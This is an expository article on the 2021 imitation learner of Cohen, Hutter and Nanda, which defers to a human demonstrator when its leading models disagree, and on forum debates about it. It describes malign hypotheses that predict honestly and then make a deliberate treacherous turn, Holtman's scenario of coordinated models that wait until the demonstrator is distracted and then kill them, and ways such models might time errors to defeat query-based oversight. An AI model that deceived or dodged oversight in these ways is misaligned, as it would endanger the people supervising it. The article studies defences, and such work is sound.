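# Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitation learner as a formal fix for malign priors

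## Malign hypotheses and the proposal to imitate a trusted person

An imitation learner, or imitator, is a program that observes how a person, the demonstrator, acts and learns to act the same way. In 2021 Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda published a design for an imitator that keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and acts only as far as the most probable models agree. Otherwise it makes a query, which means it lets the demonstrator choose the action. They proved limits on how likely the imitator is to cause events that the demonstrator would hardly ever have caused. Cohen presented the design as an answer to a problem in AI safety. An idealized predictor that considers every possible program may give weight to malign hypotheses, which are programs that predict accurately in order to gain influence and then err on purpose.

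### Bayesian prediction over programs

A Bayesian predictor begins with a class of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to every possible next observation. Each hypothesis ν also has a prior weight w(ν), the probability that it is the right one before any data come in, and the weights add up to one. When data x arrive, the predictor multiplies each prior weight by ν(x), the probability that the hypothesis gave to those data, and rescales the results so that they again add up to one. This yields the posterior weight:

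w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) ν(x) and the sum runs over all hypotheses.

The predictor forecasts with the mixture ξ. Suppose one hypothesis assigns probability 0.9 to a 1 at every step, another assigns 0.5, and both start with weight one half. After ten 1s in a row, the first hypothesis has about 357 times the weight of the second, and the mixture assigns a probability of just under 0.9 to an eleventh 1.

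Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s that the class should contain all computer programs. In the version that Mark Xu (2020) explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a program ℓ bits long has a starting weight proportional to 2^−ℓ. Each additional bit halves the weight, which favors short explanations. Running time does not affect the weight, so a program that needs a billion years to produce its first prediction counts as much as a fast one of the same length. No real computer can carry out the full calculation, and theorists study it as a standard of ideal inference.

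The method guarantees a limit on how much worse the mixture ξ can predict than the true hypothesis μ. The mixture contains the term w(μ)μ(x) and its other terms cannot be negative, so ξ(x) is at least w(μ)μ(x). A predictor's log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, added up over time. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of μ by at most log₂(1/w(μ)) bits, however long the sequence runs. For a true program of 1,000 bits, this bound is roughly 1,000 bits.

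### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that this prior is nonetheless "malign". He starts from the fact that a very short program can generate a very large world. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. Xu estimated that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading out one cell would take about 16 bytes, and allowed a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe that gives rise to agents with preferences. The starting pattern is the least certain part of the estimate, since Xu guessed that one small enough to fit in an 8-by-8 box could lead to intelligent life. But the total could be larger without undermining the argument, because Xu estimated that the observations that determine an important decision made with this prior contain at least a megabyte of information,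 so any program that accounts for them must be long anyway.

Suppose agents evolve in such a universe and study its physics. They find that the laws are simple and conclude that a program generating their world has significant weight in the Solomonoff prior. Anyone elsewhere who uses that prior is therefore relying, in part, on whatever the program reads out of the agents' world. The agents cannot see this read-out, but they can work out which places and times a short instruction would pick and put their messages there.

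With enough computing power, the agents can decide what to write by simulating other civilizations, looking for ones that use the prior to make important decisions, and reproducing the data that such a civilization would be observing. Their program then predicts those data well, so its posterior weight grows. When a false prediction would lead that civilization to do something the agents want, they supply one.

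An honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning is not certain to win this contest, because it also needs a long instruction to pick out one person's keyboard from all of space and time. The agents can also specialize, since they have no reason to predict well in universes where nobody uses the prior, or where people use a version of it that gives the agents' world little weight. (There are many versions because the length of a program depends on the programming language.) Xu guessed that this specialization gains them a factor of a million to a billion, and that attending only to important decisions gains another factor of a thousand. Together these are worth 30 to 40 bits of program length. Writers on the subject call the larger part of this advantage the anthropic update.

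One objection is that a plan to deceive must make a program longer, so an otherwise identical honest program would always outweigh it. Xu answers that the code specifies only physics and a starting state, and the agents arrive at the plan by reasoning, as people in our universe could. A harder problem is that the agents can't observe which events the program reads as output, so they must guess, and most of their guesses will fail. Xu notes that they could write to many channels at once and adds, following Christiano, that honest programs have the same problem, because the simplest ways of sampling a universe don't work for them either. Much depends on whether the two difficulties are comparable in size, and so far there are only rough estimates of either.

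Opinion on the argument is divided. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, came to take it more seriously, though with many reservations, because Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in expectation of being a computation inside the world it predicts, and an attacker might exploit that gap. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagined an oracle that runs into the same trouble by reasoning about which civilizations might be simulating it and what they would want from its advice. Cohen and Hutter (2025), however, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, list Christiano's reasoning as the "Cartesian Demon Argument" among six arguments that they think go wrong. Two of the three people behind the 2021 design therefore now reject the best-known case for the danger, at least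 as a reason to expect extinction from systems that imitate humans. A defence can still be worth having, since nobody has proved that malign hypotheses carry negligible weight.

### Why accuracy does not remove the danger

The guarantee on total log loss does not settle the question, because it limits how many large errors there can be but not when they occur. A mixture that gives probability 1/1,024 to what happens loses 10 bits at that step, so a bound of 1,000 bits allows a hundred such errors. Spread over a million predictions, the excess loss averages a thousandth of a bit per prediction, which any ordinary measure of accuracy would count as excellent.

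A malign hypothesis whose program is ten bits shorter than the true one starts with 1,024 times as much weight. As long as the two programs make the same predictions, the data multiply both weights by the same factor, so a longer record of good behaviour doesn't change their ratio. At the treacherous turn, the malign hypothesis makes its deliberate false prediction. If these two programs hold nearly all the posterior weight, the mixture favours that prediction at odds of 1,024 to 1. The next observation eliminates the malign hypothesis's weight, but by then someone may have acted on the forecast. Abram Demski (2021) makes the general point in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* that a prior can be close to optimal for prediction and still be unsafe for making decisions, because rare errors can be catastrophic when they are "selected adversarially rather than distributed randomly".

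AI safety researchers treat this as a case of a wider problem. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger distinguished the loss function people train a model on from the objective the model ends up pursuing. Outer alignment means matching the loss function to what people want, while inner alignment means ensuring that what the learning process finds does not pursue a goal other than the intended one. If a learning process finds a model that itself pursues a goal, that model is called a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and his co-authors introduced these terms in 2019, mainly with trained neural networks in mind.

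An ideal Bayesian assigns posterior weights to many programs instead of training a single network, but the weighting selects programs in a similar way. It favours them only for predictive accuracy, and a program full of agents with their own aims can be just as accurate as one that merely describes the data. One could also call this an outer alignment failure, because exact Bayesian inference already meets its own standard perfectly, but the mechanism is the same under either classification.

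Demski considered the obvious priors that might exclude such programs and gave reasons to doubt each of them. Penalizing length fails if the data come from a world that contains people, because a good model must then describe goals and planning anyway, and a few extra lines of code might be enough to make an honest model treacherous. Penalizing running time rules out simulations of whole alien histories, but not a computation that proceeds a little at a time over the months or years a system has to run. A cleverer prior might still work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda instead allow any prior that gives some weight to the truth, and change what the system does when its leading hypotheses disagree.

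### Imitation in a world that never resets

Imitation suits this approach for two reasons. First, the system predicts what the demonstrator would do next and then does it, so an accurate imitator is about as safe as the person it imitates, though a reckless demonstrator makes for a reckless imitator. Second, when hypotheses disagree about what the demonstrator would do, a demonstrator who is present can settle the question by choosing the action before any harm occurs. Disagreements about next year's weather can't be settled this way, because nobody can look up the answer in advance.

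A predictor of the whole universe would have to model a world that contains the predictor. Imitation also avoids this technical difficulty, because an imitator can just be bigger than the demonstrator it models, as Cohen remarked in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the forum post that announced the result.

Most learning systems are trained before they are used, which is risky when their actions affect the situations they will meet. A small mistake can take an imitator somewhere the demonstrator never went, where its training data are of little help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) review earlier theory on this problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. If a classifier copies the demonstrator with error rate ε on the demonstrator's path, the simplest method guarantees only that the imitator's error over T steps is below T²ε. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew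 Bagnell reduced this bound to Tε with a better training scheme, for settings where the learner can more or less recover from a mistake. With a thousand steps and an error rate of one in a million, the bound falls from 1 to 0.001.

All of that work assumes an environment that restarts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda illustrate this by contrasting a driving agent that receives a new car after every crash with one that has only a single car. Their own imitator gets no restart, even for training. It learns online, starting in total ignorance and querying the demonstrator often. It asks less and less as its models come to agree, but it can always ask again. This matters especially for malign hypotheses, since one that behaves perfectly until training ends faces no further check in a system that trains once. An online learner can still query the demonstrator at the time of the treacherous turn, provided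 it recognizes that it should ask then.

### The paper, the post and their forerunners

The paper appeared as a preprint in February 2021, and Cohen published the post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, on 18 February. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a revised version in 2022. The post and the paper describe the same result in different terms. The journal abstract is about imitation and does not mention mesa-optimizers. According to the abstract, if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability has an upper bound when the imitator acts instead. The journal version adds that, if any such event counts as "dangerous", the imitator would be relatively "safe".

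In the post, Cohen described that bound as a limit on what a mesa-optimizer could accomplish. If the demonstrator acting alone would almost never have caused the outcome a malign hypothesis steers toward, that outcome is one of the unlikely events the theorem covers. The post's title announces a formal solution, but Cohen was much more cautious in the opening lines. He did not promise that it "will definitely be easy" to get rid of mesa-optimizers in real systems, and wrote only that people investigating the question "could look here as a starting point".

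The idea of asking for help when good hypotheses disagree predates Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's paper. Demski, who named it the consensus algorithm, recalled many people discussing it in connection with inner alignment, usually with much less optimism than Cohen. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described inductive ambiguity identification, in which a learner detects that its data leave a question open and asks a person to answer it. Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning lets an agent delegate individual actions to a human advisor, so it can learn about a world with irreversible traps without falling into one.

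The imitation learner is most closely related to a pessimistic agent that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020. That agent learns from reward instead of imitating, but it is also designed to keep certain risky events unlikely. The imitator's central method comes from this agent. The imitator collects the models with high posterior weight and, for each possible action, uses the lowest probability that any of them assigns.

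## How the imitator chooses actions, and what is proved about it

At each step, either the imitator or the demonstrator picks an action from a finite list, and the environment returns an observation. A model of the demonstrator is a rule that takes the full record of past steps and assigns a probability to each action the demonstrator might choose next. The rule may depend on anything in the record, so a model can predict faultlessly for a million steps and then change.

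### The algorithm

Cohen and colleagues give the imitator a finite or countable list of such models, each with a positive prior weight. They assume realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's true policy π^d is on the list. The list could contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, with more weight on shorter programs, and the imitator would then be computable.

Before each step, the imitator updates the posterior weights using only the actions the demonstrator chose at past queries, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

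It then ranks the models by posterior weight and decides which ones to take seriously. The model in nth place joins the top set if

w(model n) ≥ α × [w(model 1) + … + w(model n)]

where α is a threshold between 0 and 1 that the programmers choose. A model in nth place holds at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so the top set never has more than 1/α members. A smaller α lets in more models.

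For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any top model assigns to it, and takes the action on its own with that probability. These lowest probabilities add up to one when the top models agree, so the imitator always acts on its own. If the models disagree, the sum is less than one, and the imitator queries with the remaining probability, θ.

### A treacherous turn in miniature

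Suppose three models remain. Two are malign, and at the treacherous turn both assign a higher probability to a harmful action b than to a safe action a.

| Model | Posterior weight | Probability of a | Probability of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| First malign model | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Second malign model | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| True model | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

An ordinary Bayesian mixture would take b with probability 0.74. With α = 0.1, the true model enters the top set if its weight is at least 0.1. Its weight is 0.2, so all three models are in the set. The lowest probability that any of them assigns to each action is 0.1, so the imitator takes each action on its own with probability 0.1 and queries the demonstrator with probability 0.8. The demonstrator picks b one time in ten when asked, so the total probability of b is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. If the demonstrator picks a, the true model's weight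 rises from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the malign models' weights fall to about 0.19 and 0.12.

With α = 0.25, the true model's weight falls short of the required 0.25, so the imitator excludes it. The two malign models agree, so θ is zero and the imitator takes b with probability 0.9 without querying. Only queries change the weights, so the malign models lose no weight for their false prediction.

### Fewer queries, with the truth still in the top set

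Theorem 1 limits querying. It bounds the expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities over the imitator's whole, endless life:

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ s, where s = |A| × α^−3 × (24/w(π^d) + 12)

Here |A| is the number of available actions. Because the sum stays finite, θ must approach zero. The expected number of steps at which θ exceeds 0.1 is at most 1,000 times s. But queries may never stop. If θ were 1/t at step t, its cubes would add up to only about 1.2, while the expected number of queries would grow without limit, though ever more slowly. The theorem does imply that the expected number of queries in the first t steps is at most s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), which is a shrinking share of t. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves, under other assumptions, that queries can also become a vanishing share of steps for an agent that must earn high reward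 in a world without resets.

The bound involves θ³ because the imitator sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ. Cohen and colleagues first study a predictor that sees every outcome. They show that a weighted mixture of its top n models converges to the truth, with squared errors that add up to at most 6/w + 3 in expectation, where w is the prior weight of the truth. A model that makes up at least a share α of such a mixture pulls the mixture's predictions toward its own, so its error is at most roughly 1/α times the mixture's. Squaring this factor gives 1/α², and summing over as many as 1/α top models gives 1/α³. For the imitator, a squared disagreement of θ² enters the sum with weight θ, as θ³. Cohen and colleagues call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether a better proof could improve it.

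Making few queries is useful only if the true model stays in the top set. By Theorem 2, it does so at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w(π^d). The proof uses the inverse of the true model's posterior weight, which is 5 in the example above. At a query, the demonstrator picks a with probability 0.9, which lowers the inverse to about 1.44, or b with probability 0.1, which raises it to 37. The average is still 5. In general, the inverse never rises on average. Since it is nonnegative and starts at 1/w(π^d), its probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α/w(π^d). As long as it stays below 1/α, the true model's weight exceeds α, which is enough to keep the model in the top set.

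In the example, if the demonstrator happens to pick b, the true model's weight falls to about 0.03, and with α = 0.1 it drops out of the top set. Theorem 2 allows for this, since its bound on the probability of such a failure, α/w(π^d), is 50% in this example. Setting α to 0.002 would lower the bound to 1%.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar reasoning to bound the probability of harm. It considers a set of theories, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. The highest estimate of harm from any theory in the set can't be an underestimate, as long as the correct theory is still in the set.

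Theorem 3 combines the first two results. While the true model is in the top set, the imitator takes each action on its own with a probability no higher than the demonstrator's. The gaps between these probabilities, summed over all actions, equal the query probability θ (0.8 in the example), so the limit on query probabilities also limits the imitator's errors. If α is below w(π^d) and the true model never leaves the top set, the expected sum of the cubed gaps is at most s/(1 − α/w(π^d)), and the imitator converges to the demonstrator.

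### Why unlikely events stay unlikely

Convergence in the long run would be little comfort if one early mistake could be fatal. The safety result depends on a simpler fact that holds at every step. While the true model is in the top set, an action can come about in two ways. The imitator may take it alone, with a probability no higher than the demonstrator's, or it may query, with probability θ, and the demonstrator may then choose that action. Adding the two gives

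P(action) ≤ π^d(action) + θ × π^d(action) = (1 + θ) × π^d(action)

In the example, b has a probability of 0.18 under the imitator and 0.1 under the demonstrator. The ratio is exactly 1 + 0.8, so the bound can't be tighter there.

Extending this from single actions to whole histories requires a fairness condition. The environment must respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it, and the demonstrator's behavior must not depend on which earlier actions came from queries. The condition fails if, for example, a customer leaves after discovering that a machine wrote the last email, or the demonstrator grows careless after being asked too often. Of Theorems 1 to 5, only 4 and 5 require fairness.

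In a fair setting, a history in which the true model never left the top set is at most (1 + θ₀)(1 + θ₁)(1 + θ₂)… times as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator, with one factor per step. This product is finite after any finite number of steps, so an event with zero probability under the demonstrator can happen under the imitator only if the true model has left the top set. The event's total probability is therefore at most α/w(π^d), which is 1% when α = 0.002 and w(π^d) = 0.2. This is the strongest guarantee in the paper, because it covers every event that is impossible for the demonstrator and does not weaken with time.

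Theorem 4 measures the overall difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much likelier the imitator makes its own histories than the demonstrator would. Over t steps, given that the truth stays in the top set and α is below w(π^d), this is at most

s^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w(π^d))² − log(1 − α/w(π^d))

The bound grows with t, but more slowly than t, so the divergence per step goes to zero.

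The divergence between two policies depends on whose behavior it is averaged over. Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain action and an ordinary Bayesian mixture gives that action a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence is about 0.001 when averaged over the demonstrator's behavior but infinite when averaged over the mixture's, because the mixture sometimes takes the action and the demonstrator never does. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that a reward-seeking agent can exploit small probabilities like this even when it is penalized for straying from a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. They suggest the 2021 imitator as a safer reference point, since Theorem 4 limits the divergence averaged over the imitator's behavior.

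Theorem 5 deals with events that are unlikely under the demonstrator but still possible. Let p be the demonstrator's probability of a bad event within t steps, and let P be the probability that the imitator causes it while the true model stays in the top set. The proof arrives at

P ≤ p × exp(t^(2/3) × (s/P)^(1/3))

and the theorem solves this for P with a few logarithms. As p goes to zero, P goes to zero too, but extremely slowly. The difficulty is that Theorem 1 limits queries only on average. A rare event could coincide with a stretch of unusually heavy querying, when the factors 1 + θ are large, and the rarer the event, the more extreme such a stretch can be. As in the case of impossible events, α/w(π^d) has to be added to P to cover the histories in which the true model drops out.

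### What the bounds amount to in numbers

If there are two actions, w(π^d) = 0.2 and α = 0.002, then s is about 3.3 × 10^10. The limit on expected queries, s^(1/3) × t^(2/3), is larger than t for the first 33 billion steps, so Theorem 1 does not rule out a query at every one of those steps.

Theorem 5 gives a weaker bound. To keep P below 1% over 1,000 steps, the demonstrator's probability of the event would have to be near e^(−1.5 million), which is a decimal point followed by some 650,000 zeros. A cruder argument gives a much better bound. No factor 1 + θ can exceed 2, so over 1,000 steps the imitator makes a history at most 2^1000 (about 10^301) times as likely as the demonstrator does, and a demonstrator probability of about 10^−303 is enough. Theorem 5 becomes stronger than this trivial bound only after roughly 10^13 steps. Neither figure would help certify a real system against an accident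 that a careful person causes once in a billion tries.

These are worst cases, and the simulation that Cohen and colleagues report went far better. Their imaginary demonstrator works at a travel agency and recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and each client wants a "yes" on each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities and 3^12 = 531,441 possible models. A client leaves once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own set does. If a client wants a feature with probability 1, a single recommendation without it is enough to make the client leave.

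With α = 10^−14, the imitator averaged about 487 queries per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client ever left. Clients ask for a restaurant at three steps in eight, so the demonstrator handled roughly one request in 25. At step 1,000, for one combination of features for the second client, the model with the most weight gave a probability of 0.22, while others in the top set ranged from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator cautiously used the lowest of these, 0.11.

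The posterior weights at that step fit a uniform prior, which would put w(π^d) at about 1.9 × 10^−6. With 17 actions (16 combinations of features, plus doing nothing), Theorem 1 then bounds the summed cubes by about 2 × 10^50. The sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway, so the theorem can't explain why the run went so well. A likelier reason is that the models were easy to tell apart. Each had fixed probabilities for each client, so every answer from the demonstrator was evidence against a large share of the wrong models. None of them could imitate the demonstrator for a while and then deliberately err, so the simulation does not test the imitator against a treacherous turn.

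### Choosing α, and Holtman's counterexample

The programmers face a trade-off when they set α. Dividing it by ten cuts the risk of losing the true model tenfold but multiplies the bound on queries by a thousand. Cohen and colleagues recommend a value a few orders of magnitude below w(π^d), but the programmers have to estimate w(π^d), and the paper gives no general method for doing so. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen pointed out that the programmers at least have to guess only this one number, and don't also need to know how likely the demonstrator is to fall into each trap the world may hold.

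Since α must be smaller than w(π^d), the bound on queries grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w(π^d). The paper suggests reducing the bound by letting the demonstrator choose the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. If half of the models confidently predict the wrong action at some step, the true model's weight nearly doubles. The method helps little if the wrong models agree with the true one throughout those N steps, as a malign model would if it started mispredicting only later.

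Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, built a counterexample around such patient models in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Every wrong model plans ahead to maximize some reward of its own. The demonstrator has a hammer and will smash the machine if it misbehaves. The models all foresee this, so they predict exactly what the demonstrator expects to see until the demonstrator is distracted. Then they all choose the same action, which kills the demonstrator, and their plans diverge only afterwards.

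Cohen agreed that the scenario was reasonable and replied that queries become rare but remain "well-timed". While the treacherous models make the same predictions as the true model, the imitator doesn't need to query. When their predictions diverge, the disagreement triggers a query. This works only if the true model is still in the top set, and Cohen said a small enough α makes that as likely as one wants.

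Holtman then gave an example with 10^10 models of equal prior weight. They all predict equally well up to the fatal moment, so their posterior weights stay equal too. With α = 10^−4, the top set holds only 10^4 models. The algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily, and if the set were drawn at random, it would include the true model with probability one in a million. Without the true model, the top models agree on the fatal action, and the imitator takes it without a query. An α below 10^−10 prevents this because all the models then enter the top set and the true one blocks the action. Holtman accepted that under this condition the approach "provably solves the inner alignment problem", at least for some meanings of the term.

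The example is consistent with the theorems, because with α = 10^−4 and w(π^d) = 10^−10, the ratio α/w(π^d) is a million and Theorem 2 gives no guarantee. It shows how much harm a wrong guess about w(π^d) can do. Lowering α to 10^−11 also has a drawback, since with two actions it raises the bound in Theorem 1 from about 5 × 10^23 to about 5 × 10^44. Whether malign models could force anything like that many queries is a separate dispute.

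Holtman also doubted that a prior favoring short programs would remove the need for such a small α, because many reward functions are simpler to write down than the demonstrator's. Cohen answered that there will be plenty of models with such reward functions, "but when they're wrong they'll get removed from the posterior". This is true of models whose errors lead to a query, but in Holtman's case with the larger α, the imitator makes the fatal error without querying. Once the demonstrator is dead, the surviving models start to disagree and the imitator does query, but it gets no answer and records this as the action of doing nothing. Models that predicted any other action lose weight, and the imitator gradually learns to do nothing. Holtman observed that, by the paper's definitions, it would then be correctly imitating a demonstrator whose policy all along was to get killed.

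## How many queries malign hypotheses can force, and when

As long as the true model stays in the top set, malign hypotheses can't make the imitator do anything the demonstrator would never do. They can still make it query, because any model in the top set can cause a query by predicting differently from the others. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many queries they can force and what they can achieve by timing them.

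### A case that needs a query at every decision

In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano described a case in which malign hypotheses force a very large number of queries. There are N hypotheses, one true and the rest malign, and N decisions, any of which could end in catastrophe. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the malign hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. At each of the other decisions, a different malign hypothesis rejects the right action while all the other hypotheses endorse it.

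If N is 1,000, the imitator sees 999 hypotheses agree and one dissent at every decision. Overruling the dissenter is safe in 999 of those decisions and fatal in one, and the imitator can't tell which, so it has to query every time. Cohen pointed out that the split changes as queries eliminate malign hypotheses, but he agreed with the conclusion.

If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, w(π^d) is 1/N, so N queries is 1/w(π^d) queries. Theorists usually hope that the number of queries or errors will grow only with the logarithm of 1/w(π^d), as a full Bayesian mixture's prediction errors do. A predictor that relies on the MAP model, the single model with the highest posterior weight, may not achieve this, because each wrong model that outweighs the true one can become the MAP model in turn and cause one error. The imitator is more like the MAP predictor in this respect, and the bound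 in Theorem 1 is larger still.

Christiano thought w(π^d) was probably below 2^(−10^14), the weight of a program 100 trillion bits long. The inverse of that bound has about 30 trillion digits, and even its base-2 logarithm is 100 trillion.

Cohen and colleagues describe much the same case in the journal version, in which one wrong model errs at the first step, another at the second, and so on. If a million models start with equal weight, a thousand queries raise the true model's weight by only 0.1% of its starting value. If half of the remaining models erred at each step instead, about twenty queries would single out the true one.

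Christiano also asked how many queries it would take to keep the probability of catastrophe within a small margin, such as 1%, of the demonstrator's own. He expected the number to grow at least in inverse proportion to the margin. Cohen doubted that any method could do better. He thought his approach could provide a guarantee of this kind but had not proved it.

### Logarithmic at first, linear later

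Cohen called the hard case "pretty preposterous" as a picture of the real world. He guessed that if the learner's first observation were the paragraph he was then writing, at least half of the models with more prior weight than the truth would have predicted some other text. As long as each new observation rules out about half of the remaining models, the number of queries grows logarithmically with the number of models that initially outweighed the truth.

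This phase ends, if it ever does, when the remaining competitors to the true model can all predict correctly and err only on purpose, each at its own time. By then the true model's weight is roughly the ratio of its prior weight to that of the treacherous models, p(true)/p(treacherous). The number of further queries is at most proportional to the inverse of this ratio, and Cohen considered that number acceptable.

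Christiano replied that the theorem then helps less, because the conclusion depends mostly on an unproved claim about how fast wrong models fail. He wanted someone to formalize that claim. Cohen agreed, but feared that this might just mean restating his English argument in symbols as "Assumption 2".

They also disagreed about the size of the ratio p(treacherous)/p(true). Christiano would not be surprised if, with models a trillion bits long, the honest model needed 100 bits more than an effective treacherous one. Those 100 bits are a ten-billionth of the total length, but they would make the ratio 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. At a billion queries per second, that many queries would take about 40 trillion years.

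Cohen objected that a single malign model with 2^100 times the weight of the true model still forces only one query. Christiano answered that adding up to 100 arbitrary bits to the malign model's program yields around 2^100 variants, all at least as probable as the true model, and Cohen accepted this. If the extra bits do nothing, however, the variants behave identically and one query eliminates them all. The number of queries depends on how many different moments the variants' treacherous turns are spread across.

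### Whether malign models would take turns

Cohen expected many malign models to err at the same moment, because some moments offer far more influence than others. When many err together, the demonstrator's answer removes them all. Spreading out their errors would wear down the demonstrator, but Cohen described this as a public good. A model that errs early loses its weight and gains nothing from the exhaustion it helps to cause.

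Christiano thought this underrated competent models. If a query is 99.99% certain at the most tempting moment for treachery but unlikely at a slightly less tempting one, a competent model will choose the less tempting moment. He then supposed that the operators will tolerate a billion queries and face a billion competent malign models. They should expect to lose at least as much as from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery, since otherwise some model has passed up a better opportunity.

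Cohen replied that the imitator does not allocate its queries in advance. The models commit to their predictions first, and any disagreement then triggers a query. If α is small enough, a malign model never gets an opportunity. It can respond by shifting a little probability among actions the demonstrator might take anyway, or by waiting in case the operators tire of queries and raise α. A model that waits forever never forces a query. Christiano's argument depends on the operators eventually refusing to answer queries, whereas Cohen's requires them to continue. Cohen preferred to measure queries as a long-run percentage of steps.

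Evan Hubinger asked why capable models wouldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they get only one chance, have no causal influence on each other, and that a model that defects benefits as much as those that cooperate. Models that defect are certain to exist, he said, because people can write them down. Hubinger replied that people can also write down models that cooperate. He argued that these would outlast the others, wait until the true model had left the top set, and then all start making malign predictions at once. Cohen replied, as he had to Holtman, that a small enough α rules this out. He added that if cooperation does not arise naturally, specifying it makes a program longer, so such models would start with little weight.

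Another commenter, Ofer, suggested that partly shared goals might make an arrangement unnecessary. A model might let a random malign rival seize control rather than accept a 0.1% chance of doing so itself and a 99.9% chance that the experiment ends. Cohen conceded that some models would reason this way but expected their total weight to be low, because a world run by a random rival would probably be worth as little to most malign models as a world run by people.

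### Kosoy's algorithm

Vanessa Kosoy responded to the hard case in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* with a simplified algorithm whose queries are easy to count. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. The true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the algorithm discards every hypothesis below δ at the start. The malign hypotheses have a total weight of at most ε. Kosoy also assumed that a predictor without malign hypotheses is safe and that a query can't make safe behavior unsafe.

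At each step, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1. The rules are:

- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if p₁ = 0, take action 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if p₀ = 0, take action 1.
- Otherwise, query the demonstrator and discard every hypothesis that predicted the wrong action.

Malign hypotheses can't account for a lead of more than ε, so the honest hypotheses would have chosen the same action without them. While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the algorithm queries only when the two sides are nearly equal, and each answer removes about half of the weight. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, the remaining weight is comparable to ε. Every later query still removes at least one hypothesis, whose weight is at least δ, so there can be only about ε/δ more. The total is roughly

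log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 2^−20 and δ = 2^−30, the first term is 20 and the second is 2^10 = 1,024, so the total is about 1,044 queries. If the number of queries were 1/δ, it would be about a billion. But if ε/δ is 2^100, the second term alone is about 1.3 × 10^30. Christiano's hard case also fits the formula, since ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/N.

The drawback of this saving is that a majority of non-malign but mistaken hypotheses can outvote the true model here, whereas in Cohen's algorithm the true model can block an action. Kosoy found it plausible that such mistakes are harmless but wanted a formal justification.

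Christiano agreed that her algorithm "settles the query complexity question" for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, he expected about (ε/δ)² queries, because a malign hypothesis could shift probabilities slightly instead of making one obvious error. In the first example above, that would be about a million queries. Cohen was a little less sure that the result would carry over, because query probabilities that shrink toward zero can still have an infinite sum unless each one is exactly zero or one.

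### How large the ratio is

The number of queries malign hypotheses can force now depends on ε/δ, and Christiano thought there was a significant probability that this ratio is 2^100 or more. Kosoy first argued that it could be that large only if the laws of our universe were much easier to compress as part of a malign simulation. In that case, Kosoy said, we would almost certainly be living in one and would have bigger problems than AI risk. Christiano replied that the simplest good predictor might reason about which aspects of reality matter, even though reality itself does not work that way.

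Kosoy later withdrew her argument because of what she called bridge rules. Besides laws of physics, a hypothesis needs rules that connect the world it describes to the learner's data, for example by specifying which computer the data come from and when. Attackers simulate situations that are worth attacking, so a malign simulation hypothesis already explains why the learner is in such a situation, which can make its bridge rules considerably shorter.

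Kosoy then sketched a modified prior that draws a world from the Solomonoff prior and passes its output through a randomly built finite-state machine, a simple device with a fixed, usually large, number of internal states. The world must have a short description but may be hard to compute, while the machine supplies bridge rules that can be long if they are easy to compute. Because every hypothesis gets a generous allowance for bridge rules, a malign one no longer gains weight by shortening them. Kosoy thought this could become a theorem.

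Christiano had once considered something similar and run into trouble with "giant" universes that perform every possible computation and leave the bridge rules to pick out the right one without a complexity penalty. Kosoy replied that there would be a penalty, since a random machine would hardly ever contain the particular states needed to select one program. Christiano also worried more generally that the anthropic update and the choice of programming language would remain as weaknesses, and that an attacker might be able to exploit any error in the prior. Kosoy thought most errors would be harmless, because attackers who evolve in the universes that a biased prior favors will tend to share the bias and target the wrong worlds.

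Cohen doubted that malign models are shorter than honest ones. He argued that the part of a treacherous model that computes the truth would be an honest model on its own, and should be shorter than the whole. This resembles the objection that Xu answered.

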